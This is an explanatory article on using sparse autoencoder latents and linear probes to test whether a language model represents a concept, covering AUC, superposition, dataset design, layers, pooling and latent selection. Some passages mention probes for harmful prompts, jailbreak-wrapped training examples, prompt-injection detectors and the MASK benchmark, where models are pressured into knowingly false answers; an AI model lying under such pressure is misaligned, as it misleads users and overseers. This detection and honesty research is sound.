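# Probing sparse autoencoder latents to test whether a model represents a concept

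## Probes, sparse autoencoders and what "represented" can mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make a prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers study how these numbers relate to things people recognise, such as the language of a text, its mood, or whether it mentions a dog. Probing is a standard way to do this. A researcher collects examples that have some property and examples that lack it, records the model's intermediate numbers for each example, and trains a small classifier on these numbers to tell the two groups apart.

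In recent years researchers have also trained such classifiers on the output of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's internal numbers as a much longer list, nearly all of it zeros. Many entries in this list seem to respond to one recognisable thing each. One entry might rise on French text and stay at zero otherwise. Whether this shows that the model represents French depends on the details of the test and on the meaning of "represents", which people use for at least four different claims.

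### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a vector, a list of numbers that later layers take as input. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. Its length varies between models. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) puts it above 10,000 for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, while for a physics model discussed below the length is 256. Models of images and sound also have activations, one for each patch of the picture or frame of audio.

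A concept is a property that people define and label, such as "this text is in French". A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict the label from the model's internal numbers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that the model and the probe are trained separately. The model's weights stay fixed while the probe learns, so the procedure doesn't link the probe to the task the model was trained to do.

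Most probes are logistic regressions. Logistic regression multiplies each entry of the activation *h* by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant until *p* is close to 1 on the positive examples (the French texts) and close to 0 on the negative ones. The vector *w* defines a direction in the space of activations, and w·h measures how far an activation lies along it. The researcher then scores the probe on examples not used in training. This kind of probe is called a raw-activation probe because it works on the activations themselves.

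Researchers often measure a probe's performance by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose the test set has two French texts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two English texts, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than both English scores, while the 0.4 is higher than 0.2 but lower than 0.6. The probe therefore ranks three of the four French-English pairs correctly, and the AUC is 0.75. (A tie counts as half a correct pair.) Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. With the same scores, classifying every text above 0.5 as French gets two texts right, while a threshold of 0.3 gets three right. The AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold, which is why *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) uses it throughout its experiments.

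### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input by way of an intermediate code. In a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, the code is usually much longer than the input, but only a few of its entries differ from zero at any one time. For an activation *h*, the SAE computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = D z + b

where W_enc and D are matrices of learned weights, and b_enc and b are learned constants. The vector *z* is the code, and each of its entries is a latent. In the basic design the function *f*, known as ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent fires on an input when its value is not zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space belonging to one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. The output ĥ is therefore a sum of dictionary directions, each weighted by how strongly its latent fires. Training looks for weights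 that make the following loss small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The difference h − ĥ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, and the loss includes its squared length. The sum penalizes every latent that fires, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty and instead kept only a fixed number of the largest latents, a design called TopK. An SAE's width is the number of latents it has, and its L0 is the average number that fire per token.

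A very small case can be worked by hand. Take activations of just two numbers and an SAE of width 3, with these dictionary directions:

- French: (1, 0)
- about dogs: (−0.6, 0.8)
- a question: (−0.6, −0.8)

Suppose the rows of W_enc are the same three directions, both constants are zero, and λ is 0.1. Suppose also that the model itself adds the French concept to the activation at strength 2 and the other two concepts at strength 1.

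A plain French text then has the activation (2, 0). Multiplying by the three rows gives 2, −1.2 and −1.2, and ReLU turns this into the code (2, 0, 0). The SAE rebuilds the activation exactly, as 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), and the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

The SAE handles a French text about dogs less well. The text's activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.8). The French row gives 1.4, the dog row gives 1.4 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.2, and the question row gives −1.48. After ReLU the code is (1.4, 0, 0), so the dog latent is inactive even though the text is about dogs. The SAE rebuilds (1.4, 0), the reconstruction error is (0, 0.8), and the loss is 0.64 + 0.14 = 0.78. The code (2, 1, 0) would have rebuilt the activation perfectly for a loss of 0.3, but the encoder, which is one multiplication followed by ReLU, does not produce it. Training would adjust these hand-picked weights, but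 an encoder shared by all inputs can still fall short of the best code for a particular input, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

SAEs used in practice are much wider. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) rewrote 512 numbers from a one-layer model as up to 131,072 latents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reached 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, only about 100 of these are active at a given time. Reconstruction error still matters at this scale. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's own activations with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's predictions worsened to the level expected of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

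### Superposition, and why latents might match concepts

The toy example has three concepts in an activation of two numbers. Superposition is the hypothesis that real models also store more concepts than they have dimensions, using overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in small networks that had to represent five input properties of differing importance in two dimensions. When the properties were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare properties are seldom present at the same time, so the network loses little by letting their directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions can hold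 only *n* directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*.

If models store things that way, single entries of an activation will respond to mixtures, and they often do. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron (an entry of the activation in certain layers) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

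SAEs seemed to offer a way to find concepts without labels. If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, a network that learns to rebuild activations as sparse sums might recover those directions, and its latents would then line up with concepts. Many of the results were encouraging. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. But Chalmers reports that just under half of the latents in the widest SAE seemed interpretable, as judged by Claude. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of such directions or whether the SAE's dictionary of directions is a convenient description after the fact.

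A sparse autoencoder's loss rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction. Any match between a latent and a human concept is a by-product, so researchers have to check for it concept by concept. Many papers call both latents and concepts "features", and so assume the match that a probe is supposed to test. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a number that the network computes, and a concept as a quality, described in words, that an input may or may not have.

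### Four claims

There is no agreed meaning of "represent" to fall back on. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a group drawn from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, admit that there may be no single concept of representation acceptable even to all of them. They sort the uses of the word instead, asking whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful and in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. For work with SAEs the dictionary needs a place as well. "The model represents concept C" can then mean any of the following:

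1. Some function of the activation recovers C.
2. A linear function of the activation recovers C.
3. One latent, or a few, isolate C.
4. The model's own computation uses C.

Claim 1 is easy to satisfy. A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain information that the text lacks, and they preserve all of the text's information as long as different sentences get different activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes from this that the word vectors of models such as BERT hold the same amount of information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. Baker and colleagues give a similar example from vision: the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but making the object's identity explicit takes a lot of further processing.

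The test for claim 1 is a flexible, non-linear probe, but such a probe can learn the task by itself. Belinkov describes a control that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019, which trains the same kind of probe on random labels that it can only memorise, then subtracts that score from its score on the real labels. Non-linear probes tended to score well on the random labels too, so little of their score remained after the subtraction.

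Claim 2 is stronger, and the difference matters because a typical layer starts with a linear function of its input. The next layer can therefore pick up a linearly readable concept in a single step, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The test for Claim 2 is a logistic probe on raw activations, scored on held-out examples.

The toy model shows how claim 1 can hold where claim 2 fails. A text may or may not be in French, be about dogs, or be a question, which makes eight kinds of text. All eight have different activations, so a lookup table could recover "about dogs" without error. Four of them have a second coordinate of zero, and their first coordinates are −1.2 (a dog question, not in French), 0 (none of the three), 0.8 (a French dog question) and 2 (French, but neither about dogs nor a question). Texts that are about dogs alternate with texts that aren't along this line, so no linear boundary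 can separate them.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved bounds on how many dimensions a model needs for its concepts to be linearly readable. If a model stores *m* concepts as directions, with at most *s* of them present at once, on the order of s·log(m/s) dimensions are enough when any decoding method is allowed. When decoding must be linear, the model needs at least on the order of (s²/log s)·log(m/s) dimensions, and on the order of s²·log m is enough. Doubling *s* therefore roughly doubles the dimensions required with unrestricted decoding and nearly quadruples them with linear decoding. Linear decoding needs more dimensions because a linear probe for one concept also picks up a little of every other concept present whose direction is not perpendicular to the probe's, and this interference adds up as more concepts are present. With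 either kind of decoding, the number of concepts can still be exponentially large in the number of dimensions, which supports superposition.

An SAE probe takes latents as its input. The test for claim 3 is a k-sparse SAE probe, which may use only *k* of them. With *k* = 1, it tests a single latent. Claim 3 is about the dictionary as much as the model, because another SAE trained on the same activations may divide them up differently.

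Go back to the toy model and leave out the questions. Four kinds of text remain, and the second coordinate is 0.8 for both kinds about dogs and 0 for the other two, so a raw-activation probe reaches an AUC of 1. The dog latent fires on the dog text that is not in French and misses the French one, which leaves it with 0.75. Even a linear probe with access to all three latents cannot separate the four, because the 0.8 that marked off the French dog text has ended up in the reconstruction error. (Claim 2 failed a moment ago with questions in the data and holds without them. Every one of these claims is relative to a set of inputs.)

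*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports an example of this gap. A linear probe on all 256 numbers of the activation predicted errors in the estimated direction of a neutrino with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the validation criteria for that task. This is good evidence for claim 2 but gives no support to the single-latent form of claim 3. It doesn't refute claim 3 outright, because several latents together might predict the errors. An SAE can split a concept among narrower latents, or a specific latent can absorb cases from a general one, so Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive latent as evidence that the information is absent.

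A ReLU latent exceeds a given positive value exactly when a linear function of the activation does. So if one such latent separates the examples at some cut-off, a linear probe on the raw activation can too, which means claim 3 implies claim 2. But none of these claims implies claim 4. Suppose the later layers of the toy model use only the first coordinate. The probe on the second coordinate still has an AUC of 1, even though setting that coordinate to zero on every input wouldn't change the output. As Chalmers puts it, probes rest on information rather than use. They detect a correlation between the activation and the input, regardless of what happens downstream.

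Testing claim 4 therefore requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes or removes what the probe reads and observes how the model's behaviour changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues did this by deleting the direction that a linear probe had found and measuring the change in performance.

Some writers use "represent", or a related term such as "feature", only for cases where claim 4 holds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a feature as a structure in activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something: it carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information,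 doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman takes a successful simple probe as evidence for the first two conditions, so even an AUC of 1 would leave the other two to be shown. Machine-learning researchers often use the term far more loosely, for any intermediate vector, so two people can agree on every number in an experiment and still disagree about whether the model represents C.

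### From neurons to latents

Belinkov traces probing back to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Early users drew broad conclusions from the classifiers' scores. Some took a low score to mean that the representation lacked the property, and some took a high score as a clue to how the model did its own task.

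Later work restricted probes to a few entries of the activation. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained k-sparse probes, which use only *k* neurons each, to detect more than 100 properties in seven open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. There are usually too many possible subsets of *k* neurons to test them all, so they first shortlisted the neurons whose average value differed most between positive and negative examples. They then either pruned the list step by step or, for small *k*, computed a provably optimal subset. Giving a probe so few weights also limits how much it can memorise.

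Early layers held many properties in superposition. The compound "social security", for instance, could be detected only from a combination of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, some neurons appeared to be dedicated to a single property, such as a text being Python code, though Gurnee and colleagues thought this could not yet be shown conclusively.

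SAEs were meant to solve the problem of mixed neurons, and the next year Gao and colleagues applied the test to latents. They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, fitted a one-variable logistic regression to every latent for every task, and kept the best latent for each task. They used the results to grade the SAE, reasoning that a good dictionary should contain a latent for a concept such as sentiment. On GPT-4, the scores improved as SAE training went on, although that training used no labels, and the best latents beat the best single entries of the raw activation. Gao and colleagues acknowledged a weakness of the test, that it relies on strong assumptions about which properties are natural for a model to have. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) later made k-sparse probing part of a standard benchmark for SAEs.

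In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tested latents as classifier inputs in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. To detect harmful prompts about biological weapons, they trained a logistic regression on the latents with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They reported that the latents could compete with the raw activations, but that the raw activations were a strong baseline and much simpler to use. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

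## Choosing the examples, the layer, the tokens and the autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues reported that three choices clearly affected their bioweapons classifiers: how they formatted the prompts, what text the SAE was trained on, and whether they read the latents at the last token or across the whole prompt. Before fitting a probe, a researcher also has to choose the examples, the layer and the SAE size. A bad choice can produce a high score when the model doesn't represent the concept, or a low score when it does.

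### Examples

A probe needs a yes-or-no label for every example, so the definition of the concept has to settle borderline cases. If the concept is "this message is spam", for example, you have to decide whether a newsletter that the recipient once signed up for counts. Existing datasets save the work of labelling, but their labels already reflect someone else's decisions about such cases. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* builds many of its 113 tasks from datasets with several categories, turning each category into a separate yes-or-no task, such as whether an athlete is a basketball player or whether a news story is about politics.

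The negatives need as much thought as the positives. If the positives are texts about banks and the negatives are random web pages, a probe can succeed by detecting the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that 18–36% of latents active on words with more than one meaning respond to the form of the word, whatever it means in context. A latent of this kind would look like a detector of financial institutions unless it was also tested on texts about river banks. Hard negatives, which share surface words or topic with the positives but lack the concept, are chosen to expose this problem.

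Simple rules can produce hard negatives in bulk. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026), one rule turns "a sustained increase in prices" into a sustained decrease. But the study applied the same five rules in training and testing, so part of a good score could come from learning the rules. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided this in a March 2025 research note on detecting harmful intent in prompts. Their hard negatives kept the harmful text but wrapped it in a harmless task, such as counting its words. They also made hard positives by adding jailbreaks, texts meant to get a model past its safety training. Some of these wrappers and jailbreaks appeared only in training and others only in the test.

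Hard negatives should have a separate AUC, because a large number of easy negatives will hide failures on a few hard ones. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports both figures for ten concepts, but it uses only two to eight hard negatives per concept. With two, each negative accounts for half of the positive-negative pairs, so one oddly worded example can move the AUC by as much as 0.5. About a hundred hard negatives per concept would be safer.

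A random split into training and test sets tends to leave near-copies of the same example in both. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) trained a text classifier to spot instructions planted in a model's input by an attacker. The classifier got 100% of a random test set right, but 70.1% of those test rows shared their first 50 characters with a training row. When three types of attack were kept out of training, its accuracy was 75.5%.

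Probes on activations have the same problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's raw activations. Its AUC was 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could predict their labels by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the SAE's latents with 96.6% accuracy. The probe's accuracy also fell on a dataset that was half malicious and half harmless, from 94.5% with other examples from that dataset in training to 69.1% without them. Ideally, then, each source supplies both classes and at least one source appears only in the test.

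### Cases the model itself gets right

The test is about what the model represents, but a label such as "spam" describes only the text. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, therefore kept only the examples that the model itself judged correctly. For the Enron-Spam emails, they showed the model a few solved examples, asked whether the next email was spam, and compared its logits for "Yes" and "No". A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. They kept a spam email if "Yes" had the higher logit and a genuine email if "No" did. For example, they would keep a spam email with logits of 3.1 for "Yes" and 1.4 for "No", and drop one with 0.8 and 2.0.

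Suppose the model mistakes a well-written spam email for a genuine one. A probe that tracks the model's judgement will classify the email as genuine, which is scored as an error against the label. A probe that relies on punctuation quirks may classify it correctly. On unfiltered data the second probe can therefore score higher, although it is the worse guide to how the model represents spam.

The filter is closer to a necessity for honesty, because a false statement is dishonest only if the speaker knows it is false. Tyagi and Heimersheim used MASK, a benchmark in which the model first answers a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and is later pressured to give a wrong date. They trained on activations from the false reply, and only for questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure.

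The filter has drawbacks. A cut-off at zero keeps emails on which the model is nearly undecided, so Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest requiring a minimum margin instead. The remaining emails are also likely to be easier, so scores with and without the filter are not comparable. Finally, the label and the model's answer agree on every remaining email, so probe scores on these emails cannot distinguish a probe for "this is spam" from a probe for "the model would say this is spam". The discarded emails can help distinguish them, because a probe that follows the model's judgement should match the model's answers on those emails rather than the labels.

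### Layer

The middle of the network is the usual place to start. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that raw-activation probes did best at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and, by a slim margin, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Smith and colleagues also got their most reliable results at layer 20, in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Tyagi and Heimersheim used layer 20 too, but they adopted it from the earlier paper without trying other layers, so their choice isn't independent evidence for it.

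SAE probes show a similar pattern. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested an early, a middle and a late layer in three Gemma models, and the middle layers typically scored slightly higher. *Less is Enough* (2026) chose layer 16 over layers 8 and 24, partly because the last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

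These are averages, and a given concept may behave differently. Fomin found no combination of layer and token that was best for every dataset. At layer 31, a probe caught 65% of one set of harmful requests when it read the last token before the model's reply, and 43% when it read the last token of the user's message. For a set of emails with planted instructions, the last token of the user's message gave the better result, 71% against 29%.

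It is worth training the same raw-activation probe at several layers and comparing them on validation examples, a part of the training data set aside for such decisions. Choosing the layer with the best test score would make that score too optimistic. The choice may also be limited by which layers have an available SAE. Fomin read raw activations at layer 31 but latents at layer 27, the deepest layer with a public SAE. A difference between two such probes could come from the layer as much as from the SAE.

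### Tokens

A text of 200 tokens has 200 activation vectors at each layer, but most probes take only one. In the models discussed here, a token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* therefore uses that activation in most of its experiments.

Every prompt to a chat model ends with the same few formatting markers, so a researcher can read the same marker each time and the two classes cannot differ in their final word. Smith and colleagues read the marker that closes the user's turn, which worked about as well as pooling over the whole prompt. They suspect that the model gathers information about the prompt's harmful content there.

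Pooling combines the values from all tokens. For latents, a common choice is to take each latent's maximum. An ordinary latent is zero on most tokens and never negative, so its maximum shows whether it fired anywhere in the text and how strongly. The maximum of a single entry in a raw activation has no such meaning, because the entry can be negative and a concept is usually a direction across many entries.

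The toy model from the previous section shows what goes wrong. Its direction for "a question" is (−0.6, −0.8), with both entries negative. Take two texts of two tokens each:

- Text A has a French token, (2, 0), and a question token, (−0.6, −0.8).
- Text B has a French token, (2, 0), and a token with none of the three concepts, (0, 0).

The maximum of each raw entry is (2, 0) for both texts, so no probe on these maxima can distinguish the text that contains the question from the one that doesn't. The SAE turns the question token into the code (0, 0, 1), and the maxima of the latents are (2, 0, 1) for text A and (2, 0, 0) for text B. The mean of the raw activations would also separate the texts, giving (0.7, −0.4) for A and (1, 0) for B. Scoring each token along the question direction and then taking the highest score would work as well, giving 1 for A and 0 for B. The raw maxima fail because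 taking the maximum separately for each entry can combine entries from different tokens into one vector.

Whether the maximum beats the last token depends on the concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared them on 60 tasks. For detecting happiness in tweets, an SAE probe had an AUC of 0.76 at the last token and 0.85 with the maximum. For judging whether answers to everyday physics questions were right, the AUC was 0.85 at the last token and 0.79 with the maximum. The difference makes sense if a happy phrase can appear anywhere in a tweet, while the correctness of an answer depends on the question and answer together.

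The mean did worse than the maximum on both of these tasks, but *AbsTopK* (2025) found it slightly better over 35 others. The SAEs it proposes have latents that can also go negative, and taking the maximum discards strong negative values, which may explain some of the difference. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) studied how latents respond when a text changes language, script or wording. It found that the maximum saturated near 1, the mean was erratic from layer to layer, and only the last token separated the conditions cleanly.

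Taking each latent's maximum across tokens also gives the probe more to overfit. Bricken and colleagues estimated that this produced about 100 times as many active latents per prompt as using the last token. The maximum did better on their synthetic prompts and worse on prompts written by people. Longer texts give every latent more chances to fire, so the two classes should have similar lengths. Leaving out the marker that opens every text is also sensible. One raw-activation probe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained to recognise AI-written text, scored higher on that marker than on any other common token in more than 2.5 million tokens of ordinary text.

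Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that published studies differ in pooling, baseline and several other respects at once, so comparing those studies cannot show which pooling is best. That would take a study that varies the pooling and holds the model, layer, data split, labels and tuning effort fixed. The raw-activation probe also needs a pooling that suits it, such as one with learned weights on the tokens.

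### The autoencoder

Most researchers take an SAE from a public collection instead of training one for a single probe. A collection may offer dozens for the same layer, with different widths and values of L0. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested every SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B in Gemma Scope, Google's collection for the Gemma 2 models. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes. Width hardly mattered, though narrower SAEs did very slightly better.

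Tyagi and Heimersheim saw the same thing on spam, where an SAE of width 16,384 and L0 408 beat one of width 262,000 and L0 259. The two SAEs differ in both width and L0, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which was responsible, but it does show that a dictionary sixteen times as large doesn't guarantee a better probe.

An SAE with more active latents per token (a higher L0) can usually reconstruct more of the activation, which gives the probe more information to use. But in *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that k-sparse probe scores peaked at an L0 of around 200 and then declined. They trained SAEs of equal width and varying L0 on two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

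They explain the poor results at low L0 with artificial data in which the true concepts are known. One experiment had five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One concept tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four concepts each included part of the direction of the concept they tended to occur with. A probe would then be using a latent that responds partly to the concept and partly to whatever usually accompanies it, the kind of latent that hard negatives catch.

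Reconstruction error does not reveal that L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited two SAEs to an L0 of 5 on data with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. The SAE with the correct directions had an error of 4.88, while the one that had learned mixtures had an error of 2.73. They suggest measuring the overlap between dictionary directions instead, by averaging the absolute cosine between all pairs. Mixed latents share components, so this average rises steeply when L0 is too low. The measure needs no labels, though they consider it better at ruling out bad values of L0 than at finding the best one.

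Tyagi and Heimersheim got a good result at an L0 of 408, well above the peak near 200, possibly because Gemma-2-9B is a larger model and its best L0 is higher. The design of the SAE matters too. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own threshold for firing, and in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests this design held up much better at high L0 than the main alternative, BatchTopK. An L0 in the low hundreds looks safer than one below 100. Many public SAEs are below 100, including the one with an L0 of 55 that *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* used for Llama-3.1-8B.

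The SAE's training text should resemble the probe's examples. Bricken and colleagues found that both the SAE's and the probe's training texts should include tags marking the human's and the assistant's turns if the model was trained with such tags, and omit them otherwise. Adding extra biology text to the SAE's training data improved their classifiers on every test set except the human-written one. Smith and colleagues also got better probes after training their SAEs further on chats.

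Some models have no public SAE, so Tyagi and Heimersheim used transcoders for five Qwen3 models. An SAE reconstructs the vector it receives. A transcoder also has a long, sparse code, but it learns to predict a model component's output from that component's input. Its latents therefore describe the component's computation, and its error is in predicting the output rather than in reconstructing an activation. A probe can use these latents in the same way, but a difference between a Gemma probe on an SAE and a Qwen probe on a transcoder may come from the tools rather than the models. Tyagi and Heimersheim found neither an SAE nor a transcoder for the largest Qwen3 model in their study, which has 32 billion parameters.

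### An example specification

Writing the choices down before fitting anything makes it harder to adjust them later to suit the result. For the concept of spam in Gemma-2-9B, the specification might look like this:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Definition | An unsolicited message that someone sent to many people to sell something or to deceive them. Newsletters that the recipient signed up for do not count. |
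| Training examples | 512 spam and 512 genuine emails from Enron-Spam, of similar lengths, with a fifth set aside for validation. |
| Hard negatives | A quarter of the genuine messages in every set: real offers from known senders, and warnings that quote a scam. Separate AUC for these. |
| Test examples | 500 per class from the rest of Enron-Spam, and 500 per class from a collection of text messages that plays no part in training. |
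| Duplicates | Remove any test message that shares its first 50 characters with a training message. |
| Filter | Main result on messages where the model's logit for the correct answer leads by at least 1. Separate results for the others. |
| Format | Plain text without chat markers, cut off at 256 tokens. |
| Layer | 20, unless a raw-activation probe does better on the validation examples at layer 9 or 31. |
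| Tokens | Maximum of each latent over all tokens except the opening marker and padding. Second run with the last token only. |
| SAE | Gemma Scope, width 16,384, L0 408. Second run with width 131,000 and L0 114, because the public website Neuronpedia has descriptions of its latents. |
| Comparison | Raw-activation probes on the same examples and layer, one at the last token and one with learned weights over tokens. |

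## Selecting latents and fitting the probe

Once the examples, layer, tokens and SAE are fixed, each text is represented by a list of latent values, 16,384 of them in the spam specification. A probe with 16,384 weights and only a thousand examples could fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, so most researchers select a few latents before fitting the probe. Using only a few also suits a test of claim 3, that one latent or a few isolate the concept.

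### The standard procedure

Tyagi and Heimersheim took their selection rule from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on every training example and pass the activations through the SAE's encoder, pooling over tokens if the specification says so. This gives a table with one row per example and one column per latent.
2. For each latent *i*, compute the absolute difference between its mean on the n₊ positive examples and its mean on the n₋ negative ones: dᵢ = | (1/n₊) Σ₊ zᵢ − (1/n₋) Σ₋ zᵢ |
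3. Keep the *k* latents with the largest dᵢ.
4. Fit a logistic regression on those *k* latents with an L1 penalty. The fit looks for the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ Σ|wᵢ|, where *y* is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and *p* is the probe's probability.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with different values of *k* and λ, and keep the combination with the best AUC on the validation examples.
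6. Score that probe once on the test examples.

Step 2 takes the absolute value because a latent that fires on the negatives is as useful as one that fires on the positives. For example, one of the 113 tasks is to determine whether a historical figure was male. The best single latent for that task had an AUC of 0.892, and its automatically generated description was "references to female individuals".

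The L1 penalty in step 4 pushes many weights to exactly zero, so *k* is only an upper limit on the number of latents the probe uses. The number of non-zero weights is worth reporting too. The study tried ten values of λ, from 0.00001 to 100,000.

The validation method in step 5 depended on the number of training examples. With more than 128, the study set aside a fifth of them for validation. With 13 to 128, it used six-fold cross-validation, which uses each sixth of the data in turn as the validation set and trains the probe on the rest. With 4 to 12, it held out two examples at a time. With three or fewer, it had to choose by the training score, which cannot reveal overfitting.

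The ranking should use only the probe's training examples, so with cross-validation it has to be redone for each fold. If the ranking uses the validation labels, it will favour latents that happen to fit them, and the validation score will be too high.

Step 6 is easy to break. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* acknowledges a slight leak of this kind, since it chose its usual values of *k* and its SAEs by looking at test scores. The scores were averaged over many datasets, so no single test set had much influence on those choices. The leak would matter more for a researcher with only one concept and one test set.

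### Latents on different scales

The difference of means depends on how large a latent's values are as well as on how well it separates the classes. Take two latents and eight examples:

| | Positives | Negatives | Difference of means | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Latent B | 30, 10, 25, 15 | 28, 8, 20, 12 | 3 | 0.625 |

Latent A separates the classes perfectly. Latent B has large activations on every example, only slightly larger on the positives, and ranks 10 of the 16 positive-negative pairs correctly. With *k* = 1, the standard rule selects B instead of A.

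Dividing each difference by the latent's standard deviation over all eight examples fixes this. The standard deviations are 0.53 for A and 7.94 for B, which gives standardised differences of 1.98 and 0.38, so A ranks first.

Tyagi and Heimersheim point out the same weakness and suggest dividing by each latent's mean instead. That would also put A ahead of B, but when the classes are the same size, any latent that is zero on every negative scores exactly 2, whether it fires on all the positives or only one. Dividing by the standard deviation distinguishes these cases. A latent with a value of 1 on one positive and 0 on the other seven examples has a standardised difference of 0.76, compared with 1.98 for A.

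Real rankings also mix good and poor latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists the eight latents with the largest differences of means for detecting the phrase "living room". One had a validation AUC of 1.0 and two others had 0.92 and 0.87, but the remaining five were between 0.67 and 0.75. This does little harm at *k* = 8, because the fit can give the poor latents small weights, but at *k* = 1 the probe's performance depends entirely on which latent ranks first. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, the earlier study found that normalising helped when *k* was below 32 and was unnecessary above that.

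The scale of a latent's values affects the fit as well as the ranking. The L1 penalty grows with the size of a weight, and a latent with small values needs a large weight to have the same effect on the output. If its values were ten times larger, a tenth of the weight would have the same effect, with a tenth of the penalty. Dividing every latent by its standard deviation on the training examples before ranking and fitting deals with both problems.

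### Other ways to rank latents

Mutual information measures how much knowing a latent's value reduces uncertainty about the label. With equal classes, the label has one bit of uncertainty. Latent A removes all of it, so its mutual information with the label is one bit. Mutual information doesn't depend on the latent's scale, but it can be high for patterns that a logistic probe cannot use. For example, a latent that is always 5 on positives, and either 0 or 10 on negatives with equal frequency, has a mutual information of one bit but an AUC of 0.5.

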